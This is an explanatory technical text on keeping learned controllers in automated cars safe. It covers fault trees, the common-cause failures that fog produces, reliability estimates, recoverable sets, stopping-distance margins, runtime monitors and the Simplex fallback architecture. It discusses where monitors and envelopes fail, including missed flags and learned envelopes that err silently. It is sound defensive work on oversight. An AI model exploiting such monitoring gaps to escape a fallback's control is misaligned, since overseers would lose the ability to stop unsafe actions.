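System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands in a system, whether or not any part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the need for this with the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when very sensitive sensors in the legs reported touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were expected, but nobody had put them in the software requirements. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) locates the problem in the process model, the computer's internal representation of the thing it controls, which had the lander already on the ground.

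Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the usual steps. Analysts define the accidents to prevent, draw the control structure (which part commands which, and what feedback it gets), look for unsafe commands, work out how each could come about and write safety requirements against them. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which for braking are:

- the car does not brake for a truck;
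- it brakes on a clear road;
- it brakes too early or too late;
- it brakes for too long or releases the brakes too soon.

Most of the detector's failure modes reappear here as reasons for an unsafe command. The last item adds a case missing from the FMEA table, in which the detector detects the truck, loses it halfway through braking and lets the car speed up again. A requirement to guard against this could have the car keep braking until the lidar also shows a clear road. Engineers can write this requirement without a failure rate, but STPA does not rank it against other requirements.

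The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods comes largely from its proponents. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that FMEA, fault trees and similar methods did, plus others, at lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares the methods on an automatic emergency braking system, but it uses a framework for predicting whether people will adopt a technology, so it has less bearing on how many hazards each method finds.

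Analysts have mostly applied STPA to learned systems as finished products. Of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed, only two also modelled development. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds the training process. They tried it on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. DeepSTPA treats a developer's omission of a goal from the reward as a possible cause of unsafe commands, just like a faulty sensor. They rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive and more expensive than ordinary STPA, but don't report how many extra hazards it found. Some of the causes it identified, such as poor performance on new data, would apply to almost any network.

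### A fault tree for the car

To say how likely a crash is, engineers need a method that combines probabilities. A fault tree has the accident, called the top event, at its root. Gates connect it to the events below. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs just one. At the bottom are the basic events, for which the engineer has to supply probabilities. For the car, the fallback controller is an emergency brake with its own lidar and computer:

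```
Car hits the obstacle
└─ AND
   ├─ Obstacle in the lane
   ├─ Detector misses it
   └─ Emergency braking fails
      └─ OR
         ├─ Lidar misses the obstacle
         └─ Emergency computer hangs
```

The tree includes the obstacle, although it is not a failure, because a missed detection can cause harm only if an obstacle is present. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets. Both contain the obstacle and the detector's miss, and one adds the lidar's miss while the other adds the hung computer.

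Suppose the car meets an obstacle once every 100 hours, the lidar misses 0.5 per cent of obstacles and the computer hangs on 0.1 per cent of demands. For the OR gate, emergency braking fails with probability 1 − (0.995 × 0.999), or about 0.006. For the AND gate, the engineer multiplies. If the detector's miss probability is p, the crash rate is

0.01 × p × 0.006 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ × p per hour

Fault-tree analysis normally presupposes precisely known probabilities, as *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) points out. Suppose the developer can defend only a range for p, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². The same paper describes the property that makes ranges manageable: fault trees are coherent, meaning that the failure of a basic event never lowers the probability of the top event. An engineer can therefore calculate the result twice, once with each end of the range. Here the crash rate is between 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 6 × 10⁻⁷ per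 hour. (*Fuzzy Fault Trees* goes further and uses fuzzy numbers, which also grade how plausible each value in a range is.)

If the limit is 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, the car passes at one end of the range and fails at the other. The engineer can still calculate that the detector's miss probability must be no more than 0.0017. The hypothetical detector, with 1 per cent of hours in fog, had an average miss probability of 0.0011. By this calculation it passes, with 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour.

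### What fog does to an AND gate

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the events are independent, and these are not, because the lidar also struggles in fog. Suppose its average miss rate of 0.5 per cent comes from missing half of all obstacles in fog and almost none otherwise.

| | Fog, 1% of hours | Other weather, 99% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0011 |
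| Emergency braking fails | 0.5 | 10⁻³ | 0.0060 |
| Both | 0.05 | 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two average failure probabilities gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is 76 times as high. Only about one in 5,000 of these double failures happens outside fog. Once the detector has missed an obstacle, there is a 91 per cent chance that the car is in fog, so emergency braking fails nearly half the time, compared with 0.6 per cent of the time on average.

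The crash rate is therefore about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 50 times the limit. It is also eight times the top of the range calculated above, even though the detector's average miss probability was well inside the range the developer had defended. The mistake was in the gate, so an interval for the detector does not account for it.

The exact relation is

P(both fail) = P(detector misses) × P(braking fails) + covariance

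The covariance measures how far the two failure probabilities rise and fall together from one condition to another. It is zero if either probability is the same in all conditions. Suppose the maker replaces the lidar version with an emergency brake that fails on 1 per cent of demands in any weather. Its average failure probability is higher, 0.01 instead of 0.006, but the probability of a double failure falls by a factor of about 45, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

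Even without knowing how two events depend on each other, an engineer can use a bound, because the probability that both happen cannot exceed the probability of the rarer one. Here the bound is 0.0011, the same as the probability without the emergency brake. Pan and colleagues recommend bounds that allow for dependence, and warn against multiplying component reliabilities unless evidence supports independence under the given conditions. They cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

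Conventional engineering has the same problem. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Valves and fans should have cleared the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered their control system. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues, who built fault trees for industrial systems at Siemens and Bosch, warn in *Model-based Reliability and Safety* (2018) that analysts should not copy the branch for a redundant channel without a precise analysis of common causes. Analysts can find a shared power supply on a wiring diagram, but not a common cause such as fog.

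### Estimating the detector's entry cell by cell

Researchers have tried to better estimate the detector's failure probability for use in the fault tree. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed attempt. Co-author Xingyu Zhao also worked on conservative Bayesian inference for cars.

The procedure begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which specialists apply guide words such as "no", "wrong" and "too late" to each flow of data in a system. In one example, an underwater vehicle inspects pipes and cables, and a wrong value from its object detector can lead to erratic navigation and a collision with the equipment. The analysts turn each cause and its consequence into a chain of events, which becomes a branch of a fault tree. They can then work backwards through the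 tree from a tolerable accident rate to the misclassification probability that the detector must achieve.

For the car, the reverse calculation gave a required miss probability of 0.0017. If emergency braking fails after nearly half of all misses, the requirement becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Dong and colleagues could not complete this step for the underwater vehicle because they had no accident target. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators, but found data on it lacking.

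To estimate what the detector does achieve, they divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The overall misclassification probability is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network gets an input in that cell wrong. This is the same weighted average used for driving conditions, but over a huge number of tiny cells instead of a few kinds of weather. Smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution gives estimates of the Opᵢ. Feeding the network many slightly altered inputs from each cell gives estimates of the λᵢ.

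On a simple dataset of points in a square divided into 62,500 cells, the method estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49 per cent, with an upper confidence bound almost the same. But the network misclassified 1.8 per cent of the test points. If those points came from the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, 1.8 per cent is an unbiased estimate of the same probability. The gap was wider with sparser training data, where the test error was 8 per cent and the method's estimate was 0.83 per cent, and narrower with denser data, where they were 0.79 and 0.52 per cent.

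Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the network's robustness, its ability to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. Another likely reason is that, in cells with no labelled data, the method takes the network's own most frequent answer as the correct one, so a cell that the network gets completely wrong counts as nearly perfect. The regions that matter most for safety are those where the network performs really badly, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method's assumption is a strong one if the network has such regions.

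Images have far too many cells to check, so the method compresses them and tests a random sample of cells. It also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, an assumption Dong and colleagues call "hard to justify in practice". The method covers only classification, so it gives no number for the "misplaced" and "late" rows of the FMEA table.

The cells could in principle also solve the fog problem. An engineer would estimate the probability that emergency braking fails in each cell, multiply it by the miss rate in that cell, and then add the products across cells. Passing a single overall λ to the fault tree loses the information about which cells the misses occur in.

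### Combining several kinds of evidence

Burton does not expect any one measurement to settle the failure rate, and proposes to infer it from four kinds of evidence:

- the failure rate in representative tests;
- tests for particular weaknesses, such as errors that persist over consecutive images;
- the share of the model's errors that checks catch during operation;
- improvements in design, such as better training data.

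Each kind gets its own target, and together they should make it credible that the system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton calls this last step a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible, but gives no way to calculate its size.

The third item accounts for dependence better than the simple fault tree does. Burton defines it as the share of the model's errors that the checks detect, so the emergency brake should be tested on obstacles that the detector has missed. In the example, the brake stops the car for 99.4 per cent of all obstacles but for only 54 per cent of the missed ones. An engineer who tested it on ordinary obstacles would record 99.4 per cent and again get the wrong answer.

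Measuring the second figure requires a set of real misses that includes fog in the right proportion. Burton's working formula for the measured failure rate weights every sampled input equally, so its accuracy depends on how the samples are chosen. For example, with a test set that contained no fog, the emergency brake's figure would be 99.9 per cent.

### Updating the probabilities while driving

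A Bayesian network can represent the fog directly. It is a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events with arrows leading to it. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees, so an engineer can convert the car's tree and add fog as a common cause of both failures. The network then gives the correct 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. It can also update this probability as evidence arrives. The probability that both systems fail at the next obstacle rises to 0.05 if a sensor reports fog and falls to 10⁻⁷ if it reports clear air. The car could use these updates to slow down in fog and drive normally otherwise.

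In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) tested a Bayesian network of this kind on a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following a human-driven one. A learned classifier reads speed-limit signs. A monitor called SafeML compares each image's pixel values with those of the training images for the reported sign, and flags the reading as unreliable if they differ too much. The Bayesian network combines this flag with speed, distance and sensor quality to estimate the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". The last state calls for a fallback mode, such as a degraded form of adaptive cruise control.

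Without the monitor, "fully safe" was the most probable state, at 42 per cent, whenever the vehicle kept to the limit the classifier had read, even if that reading was wrong. The monitor flagged eight of the ten cases shown, and in all eight "critical ML failure" became the most probable state, at 42 or 54 per cent. The classifier had misread six of these eight signs and read the other two correctly, so those two were false alarms.

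Missed detections are harder to judge. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge occasional misses and present the two unflagged cases as examples of wrong readings that get through. In one of them, the network again ranks "fully safe" first. But their table gives the same predicted and true sign for both cases, so the experiment provides no usable count of misses.

Because the researchers kept the distances fixed, the 16 runs with and without the monitor produced only four different sets of probabilities. These depended on whether the monitor had raised a flag and whether the readings put the vehicle within the limit, so a four-row lookup table would have given the same results. The experiment shows that a flag can override reassuring readings from other sensors, but it does not test whether the probabilities are right. Someone still has to supply the probability that a reading is wrong when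 the monitor stays silent, which depends on the monitor's unknown miss rate. The network also covers only the hazards, such as fog, that someone thought to include.

### Cut sets without probabilities

None of these methods produces a failure rate that an engineer could defend for unfamiliar roads. Pan and colleagues accept this limit for incident reports that come without a record of miles or hours of use, and classify causes from them without calculating rates.

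Engineers can find minimal cut sets without knowing failure rates, because the sets depend only on the structure of the tree. If the maker removes the lidar to save money and has the emergency brake read distances from the detector's object list, a miss by the detector disables both branches. The smallest cut set then shrinks to two events, an obstacle in the lane and a miss, so a single miss is enough for a crash whenever an obstacle is in the lane. This is true whether the miss probability is 10⁻² or 10⁻⁶, and an engineer can see it before the network is trained.

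Adding the brakes to the tree reveals another small cut set, an obstacle and a hydraulic failure, because both controllers use the same hydraulics.

The invented obstacle needs its own fault tree, in which the top event is that the car brakes hard on a clear road and the vehicle behind hits it. Either the detector or the emergency system can trigger the braking, so they feed an OR gate in this tree. One cut set is an invented obstacle and a following vehicle that is too close to stop. Another is the same following vehicle and false lidar returns that trigger the emergency system. The emergency system therefore makes false braking more likely, although it protects against missed obstacles.

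Höfig and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in an industrial display that combines sensor data with satellite positions received over two channels. The position data is lost completely only if both sources are lost. For erroneous data, the analysts used only OR gates, on the pessimistic assumption that a fault in any component could cause the error. A second channel protects well against a component that stops producing output, but learned detectors seldom fail that way. It helps against a wrong output only if something compares the two channels and has a safe response when they disagree.

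Cut sets can still make a design look safer than it is. Every cut set in the original tree, with a separate lidar, has at least three events, and the tree does not include fog. Engineers therefore check each cut set for conditions that would make several of its events likely at once. For the detector and the lidar, they would find fog, heavy spray and perhaps dirt on a shared windscreen. The search requires knowledge of the sensors but not probabilities, and it gives the maker a reason to choose a different sensor for the emergency brake or to keep the car out of fog.

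## How is a monitored envelope drawn?

A fault tree can show that a separate emergency brake protects the car, but it doesn't give the distance from the truck at which the brake must take over. To find that distance, engineers work out which combinations of distance and speed still allow the fallback controller to prevent a crash. They then set the monitor to trigger before the car leaves that safe range, early enough to leave time for the takeover.

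### Allowed, recoverable and monitored states

The allowed set contains every state that currently breaks no safety limit. For the car, a state is its distance to the truck and its speed, and every state with some distance left is allowed at any speed. The recoverable set contains the allowed states from which the fallback controller can keep the car from hitting the truck from then on. The monitored envelope lies inside the recoverable set. The learned controller may keep control within this envelope, whose edge is the trigger threshold.

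In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car moving at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away is in the allowed set but not in the recoverable set. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 167 metres to stop. To stop within two feet, it would have to brake about 270 times as hard.

The trigger threshold has to lie inside the recoverable set because the monitor and brakes take time to react. At the edge of the set, full braking would have to begin immediately.

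In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a study of learned controllers in mobile phone networks, Al-Eryani (2026) describes confusing the allowed and recoverable sets as a common error. The term "safe set" makes them easier to confuse, since Hobbs and colleagues use it for the recoverable set and Al-Eryani uses it for the allowed set.

The allowed states and the recoverable states can be the same set. In one of Al-Eryani's models, a phone mast's deviation from its target load grows by 8 per cent per step if nothing corrects it. A fallback strong enough to cancel that growth can hold the load at the limit, so every allowed state is recoverable. A car cannot do this because it keeps moving forward while it brakes.

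The recoverable set also depends on the car's fallback. A fallback that can swerve into an empty lane may recover from states where one that can only brake would not. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller, because otherwise it could not undo the learned controller's actions.

### Stopping distance and margins

For a car driving straight at an obstacle, the recoverable set follows from school physics. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels

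v/2 × v/a = v²/(2a)

A state is recoverable if the distance d to the truck is at least v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is its maximum braking deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 6 m/s², the car needs 400/12, or 33.3 metres. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a vehicle whose maximum braking deceleration is one unit.

Under full braking, the distance to the truck and the distance the car needs to stop shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts braking with five metres to spare stops five metres from the truck.

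The trigger threshold also has to allow for the takeover. Suppose the brakes take effect half a second after the car crosses the threshold, and the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until then. The car travels 10.4 metres in that time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 38.5 metres to stop, for a total of 48.9 metres. If the sensor can overestimate the distance to the truck by two metres, the monitor has to trigger at a reading of 50.9 metres.

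| Assumptions, each added to those above | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest speed allowed at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Instant braking at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 24.5 m/s |
| Takeover takes 0.5 s at constant speed | 43.3 m | 21.7 m/s |
| Car accelerates at 3 m/s² during takeover | 48.9 m | 20.3 m/s |
| Position error of 2 m | 50.9 m | 19.8 m/s |
| Wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 70.2 m | 16.3 m/s |

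An error in the speed reading matters too. If the car is going half a metre per second faster than its sensor reports, it needs about two metres more.

The takeover delay and the position error change only the trigger threshold, but a wet road shrinks the recoverable set itself, moving its boundary at this speed from 33.3 to 50 metres from the truck. A monitor set for a dry road would trigger at 50.9 metres, leaving almost no distance for the takeover. In the table's worst case, but with an accurate position reading, the car would hit the truck at 11.7 m/s.

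ASTM's drone standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. These delays include the time to detect that the system has crossed the threshold, select a fallback, start it and switch to it.

If designers made the margins very large, the monitor would interrupt good driving. Suppose the learned controller brakes gently, at 3 m/s², to stop two metres behind the truck. With the dry-road margins above, the monitor takes over when the car is 17.7 metres away and has already slowed to 9.7 m/s, although nothing is wrong. If the learned controller brakes to stop five metres behind the truck instead, it never crosses the threshold. A developer can avoid such false alarms by training the learned controller to leave more room, or by making less pessimistic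 assumptions about what that controller might do during a takeover.

The designers of Auto GCAS, a US Air Force system that pulls a fighter jet up when its pilot is about to hit the ground, measured how early it could take over. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots in a 1995 study flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. The designers concluded that a takeover less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not be a nuisance. The car's dry-road threshold is within that limit, since at 20 m/s the car covers the 17.6 metres between 50.9 and 33.3 in 0.9 seconds.

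### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Most vehicles ahead of a car are moving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, extend the calculation to them in a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their minimum distance behind a vehicle going the same way is

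d = vt + ½ct² + (v + ct)²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's own speed, t its response time, c the hardest it might accelerate during that time and a the braking it can count on. The vehicle ahead travels at speed u and brakes at a rate of at most b. For a stationary truck the last term is zero, and the running example's values give 48.9 metres again. If the truck is also doing 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the distance falls to 23.9 metres.

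Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives a short proof that this distance is enough if the car ahead can brake harder than the car behind. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once the car behind has stopped, so ruling out a collision at those two moments is sufficient.

The distance depends heavily on the chosen parameters. In an example Hasuo quotes, with a quick response of 0.3 seconds but comfortable braking at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 59.1 metres behind a stationary truck. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests cars against a model linked to a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping. Its regulatory parameters are a 0.75-second reaction and a two-metre gap at standstill. At the same speed, if the car does not accelerate before braking, they give 67 metres with comfortable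 braking at 4 m/s² and 50.3 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s².

The hardest parameter to justify is b, the maximum braking assumed for the vehicle ahead, because the car cannot determine the true value. If the vehicle ahead hits something and stops dead, the proof no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an unlimited b would cover this case, but the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the parameter values.

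The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, assuming that other road users behave reasonably. Even with good values, they do not guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car with neighbours on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The guarantee is therefore narrower than the one the recoverable set provides for a stationary truck, where nobody else's behaviour matters.

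### Computing the recoverable set beforehand

For a car that can steer, slide and lose grip, the recoverable set seldom has a simple formula. Engineers can compute the set in advance and store it, so the monitor only has to look up whether the current state is inside it.

Reachability analysis works backwards from a crash. A computer divides the states into a grid and finds every state from which worst-case disturbances, such as wind, would cause a crash whatever the controller does. The best possible controller can recover from all the other states, but a simple fallback can recover from only some of them. The result is close to exact, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 51 points per variable, three variables need about 130,000 grid points, four need 6.8 million, and a car model with eight would need 46 trillion.

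Until recently, such a computation usually took minutes to hours, so engineers ran it once and reused the result. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a three-variable problem in 9 milliseconds on a single graphics card, fast enough to recompute the set while a robot moves. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid and 0.22 seconds on a finer one. The finer grid took about seven times too long for a controller that runs 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for problems with more than four variables. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) says grid methods in general are limited to fewer than about six variables.

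The edge of the set also depends on numerical choices. In the four-variable problem, where one vehicle chases another, the region from which the pursuer succeeds was about 7 per cent smaller than the region computed by an established program. The two results agreed to within 0.6 per cent once Weekly and Bayen matched the numerical settings. Underestimating a danger region that a vehicle must avoid makes the envelope too large, so the trigger threshold also needs a margin for numerical error.

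Lyapunov functions avoid the grid. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, similar to energy, that the fallback controller always reduces. If the system starts below some level of it, it stays below that level. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a weight on a damped spring has to keep both its position x and its speed v between −1 and 1. They use the function

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

With the given fallback, V changes at the rate −0.2x² − 2v², which is never positive. All states with V below 1 lie within the limits, so a weight that starts in any of them always stays within the limits.

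The drawback is that the set is too small. The states with V below 1 form an ellipse that covers 69 per cent of the allowed square. A weight at x = 0.95 that is moving back towards the centre at half the speed limit would settle safely, but V is 1.26 in that state, so the monitor would intervene.

A barrier function describes the edge of the set more directly. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. For the car, the distance to spare works:

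h = d − v²/(2a)

The designer has to show that the fallback has a command that keeps h from falling at the edge of the set. If the car accelerates at rate c, h changes at the rate −v(1 + c/a). Under full braking, c equals −a and the rate is zero, so the car can stay in the set. With a barrier function, the designer only has to show that the system stays in the set, not that it settles down, as with a Lyapunov function. Some filters also use h to limit the learned controller's commands before the car reaches the edge.

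Checking either function during operation takes a few multiplications, but finding one is usually difficult. According to Hobbs and colleagues, software can search for one automatically if polynomials describe the system's motion, but this takes a moderate to large amount of computation and generally doesn't scale to complex systems.

Neural networks can approximate the result of reachability analysis for much larger systems. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained networks on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, and their safety filter also kept a small radio-controlled car from colliding. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that such networks can err in either direction. In a rare arrangement of obstacles,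 the network may label an unsafe state safe without any sign of the error. Their training method therefore starts from a cautious set and enlarges it towards the true one.

A learned envelope has an unknown error rate, just as the learned controller does, so it brings back the problem the monitor was meant to solve. A method that errs only on the side of caution would largely avoid this, but someone has to verify that it does so for every arrangement of obstacles the car could meet.

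### Checking a fallback trajectory during operation

The monitor can test just the state the system is about to enter, without a map of the whole recoverable set. In the procedure that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor predicts the next state from the learned controller's command and simulates the fallback from there. It passes the command on only if the simulated system stays within its limits and ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe. That region can be a standstill for a car, a circle at a clear altitude for a fixed-wing aircraft, or an orbit that keeps a spacecraft away from others.

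This works for more complicated systems than a grid does, and engineers can update it easily. If the car's load changes, they change a number in the simulation instead of recomputing the whole set. But the simulation's errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre, and because it checks only separate moments, it can miss a brief violation between them.

The two approaches combine well. A larger region computed beforehand shortens the manoeuvre that the monitor has to simulate.

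*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three online methods in simulation. Average computing times ranged from 1.3 to 28 milliseconds per check. In a highway simulation with an eight-variable car model, even the slowest method finished within the 50 milliseconds between checks. A full grid for that model would be too large to compute.

The highway test also showed that a monitor can intervene even when the main controller is driving in a clear lane. The fallback was to move to an empty lane farther over, with another vehicle in the lane between. Model predictive shielding, which lets the main controller continue only if the fallback would still work one interval later, left the main controller in charge just 67.5 per cent of the time. Gatekeeper, which searches up to six seconds ahead for a later moment at which the fallback would work, never intervened in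 five trials.

The advantage of gatekeeper depends on predicting what the main controller will do over several seconds. This is realistic for the conventional lane-following controller in this test, but much harder for a learned controller that reacts to camera images. Until the later moment arrives, the car may also be outside the recoverable set, in a state from which the fallback would fail. A fallback that braked in the car's own lane would probably have avoided most of the needless interventions without this risk. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods are limited by the quality of their fallback and their model of the vehicle.

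### Where monitor and fallback both work

A car's threshold of 50.9 metres is useless if the lidar can see only 40 metres ahead. ASTM deals with this through coverage, the set of operating points at which the protection works:

coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each F is the set of points where one fallback is known to keep the system safe, and each M is the set where one monitor is known to detect trouble. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the points that both sides share, so at least one fallback and at least one monitor work at every covered point. The standard requires designers to compute the set of covered points and to use the system only inside it.

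Suppose the car's lidar reliably detects a truck at 80 metres in clear weather. With the dry-road margins, the car has coverage up to 26.3 m/s. If heavy rain cuts the lidar's range to 40 metres, the limit drops to 17.2 m/s. If the rain also reduces braking to 4 m/s², it drops to 14.1 m/s. A car doing 20 m/s in that rain has no coverage, even on an empty road, because it may detect a truck too late to stop. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report the sensors an envelope depends on and its maximum delay, along with the sets.

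The formula can overstate the protection if a system faces more than one hazard. For example, a second monitor might track the painted lines to detect lane departures. Where rain has blocked the lidar but the lines are still visible, the lane monitor and the brake both work, so the formula could count the point as covered even though no monitor there would detect a truck. Designers can avoid this by computing coverage separately for each hazard.

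Inside the coverage, ASTM divides operation into regions. In the nominal region, the system is within the trigger threshold and the learned controller has control. Beyond the threshold lies the recovery region, where a fallback has control. The outer limits of that region are the predefined bounds, and if the system crosses them, the runtime assurance has failed. In terms of the car, the standard's four scenarios are:

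- the learned controller brakes in time and the car never leaves the nominal region;
- the car crosses the threshold, the fallback slows it, the truck drives off and the learned controller gets control back;
- the fallback stops the car close behind the truck and holds it there, safely but still in the recovery region;
- the fallback cannot stop the car in time and it hits the truck.

The name "recovery region" is a little misleading, because the region includes states outside the recoverable set. If the predefined bound is contact with the truck, a car 20 metres away at 20 m/s is in the recovery region but can no longer stop in time. ASTM rules this out indirectly, by requiring a threshold at which the fallback can still keep the system within the bounds.

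### The operational design domain

All the distances so far depend on conditions such as grip and visibility. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers say it may operate, such as dry city streets in daylight at up to 20 m/s. This domain is a second envelope, and the envelope of motion is valid only inside it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, but most systems of this kind use values that engineers chose at design time. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites research showing that fixed values for braking and friction are either unsafe or too cautious when real conditions vary. A car that always assumed braking of 4 m/s² would be safe on the wet road in the example but unsafe on ice, and on a dry road it would need 70.2 metres when 50.9 would be enough.

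To adapt the envelope, the car has to know the current conditions, which are harder to measure than its distance and speed. For example, a car can measure tyre grip well only by braking or turning quite hard, and the result applies to the road it has just driven over. Other limits, such as "light traffic" or "good visibility", have no single sensor reading. A condition may also prevent sensors from detecting it, as when fog hides the objects a camera would use to judge visibility.

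Physical motion also gives more warning than a change in road surface. A car can only gain speed or close on a truck at a limited rate, so a monitor can calculate how soon it could reach the threshold. No similar equation predicts when dry asphalt will give way to a patch of ice. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the truck, is nine metres inside its dry-road envelope. If the road there is wet, the car is ten metres past the threshold at the same distance and speed.

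*VLM-CASE* proposes to adjust the envelope with a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text. Such a model could detect a wet road, which a fixed setting would not account for. But if it misclassified a wet road as dry, the monitor would trigger nearly 20 metres too late. A developer can limit the effect of such errors by letting the model tighten the envelope but never loosen it beyond a setting that engineers have checked for the whole operational design domain.

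An operational design domain covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. Developers therefore add monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs, but these can raise false alarms on harmless images and miss hazards such as ice on a familiar-looking road.

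## How does control pass to the fallback controller and back?

Once engineers have chosen a trigger threshold, they need a mechanism that applies it and sends the right command to the brakes many times a second. The standard design is the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha and colleagues. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, trace it to the need to safely upgrade control programs in use. A new and possibly faulty program could run the system because an older, verified one was available to take over.

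### One cycle of the Simplex architecture

In each cycle, the learned controller proposes a command. The monitor predicts where that command would take the system by the next check and tests whether the fallback controller could still recover from there. The switch passes on the proposed command if recovery would still be possible, and the fallback controller's command otherwise.

Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes respond at once. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 36 metres from the truck, and needs 33.3 metres to stop. If the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², a tenth of a second later the car will be 34.0 metres away and need 34.3 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. If it proposes to brake at 3 m/s², the car will again be 34.0 metres away but need only 32.3 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the command.

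A monitor can also be designed for the worst possible command, whatever the controller proposes, as with the fixed threshold of 50.9 metres. This design is simpler to check but causes more false alarms.

In pseudocode, the rule is:

```
repeat every 0.1 seconds:
    proposed = learned_controller(state)
    next_state = predict(state, proposed)
    if margin(next_state) > buffer:
        send proposed to the brakes
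    else:
        send fallback(state) to the brakes
```

For the car, the margin is the distance to spare, h = d − v²/(2a), and the buffer covers delays and measurement errors.

The switching test is easy to write backwards. Hobbs and colleagues print a rule for a switching monitor that gives the fallback control when h ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number. Taken literally, this rule would make the car brake on an open road and return control to the learned controller just before a crash. It appears to be a misprint for h ≤ ε, since they describe the fallback as acting near the boundary and their pseudocode has the inequality in the right direction.

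### Four trusted components

ASTM's drone standard, F3269-21, divides the trusted part of the system into four components. Designers must develop each one to a level of rigour set by a safety assessment, but the learned controller is exempt.

- **Input manager.** It checks data before any other trusted component uses them. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares readings with a model of how the system moves. At 20 m/s, the lidar distance to a stationary truck should shrink by two metres every tenth of a second, so a jump from 50 to 80 metres is suspect.
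- **Safety monitor.** It compares the system's behaviour, the learned controller's output or both with the trigger threshold, and selects who has control.
- **Switch.** It takes instructions only from the monitor and passes on the selected command.
- **Recovery function.** This is the fallback controller. It may use only data from the input manager, and its output has to be ready at the moment the monitor selects it.

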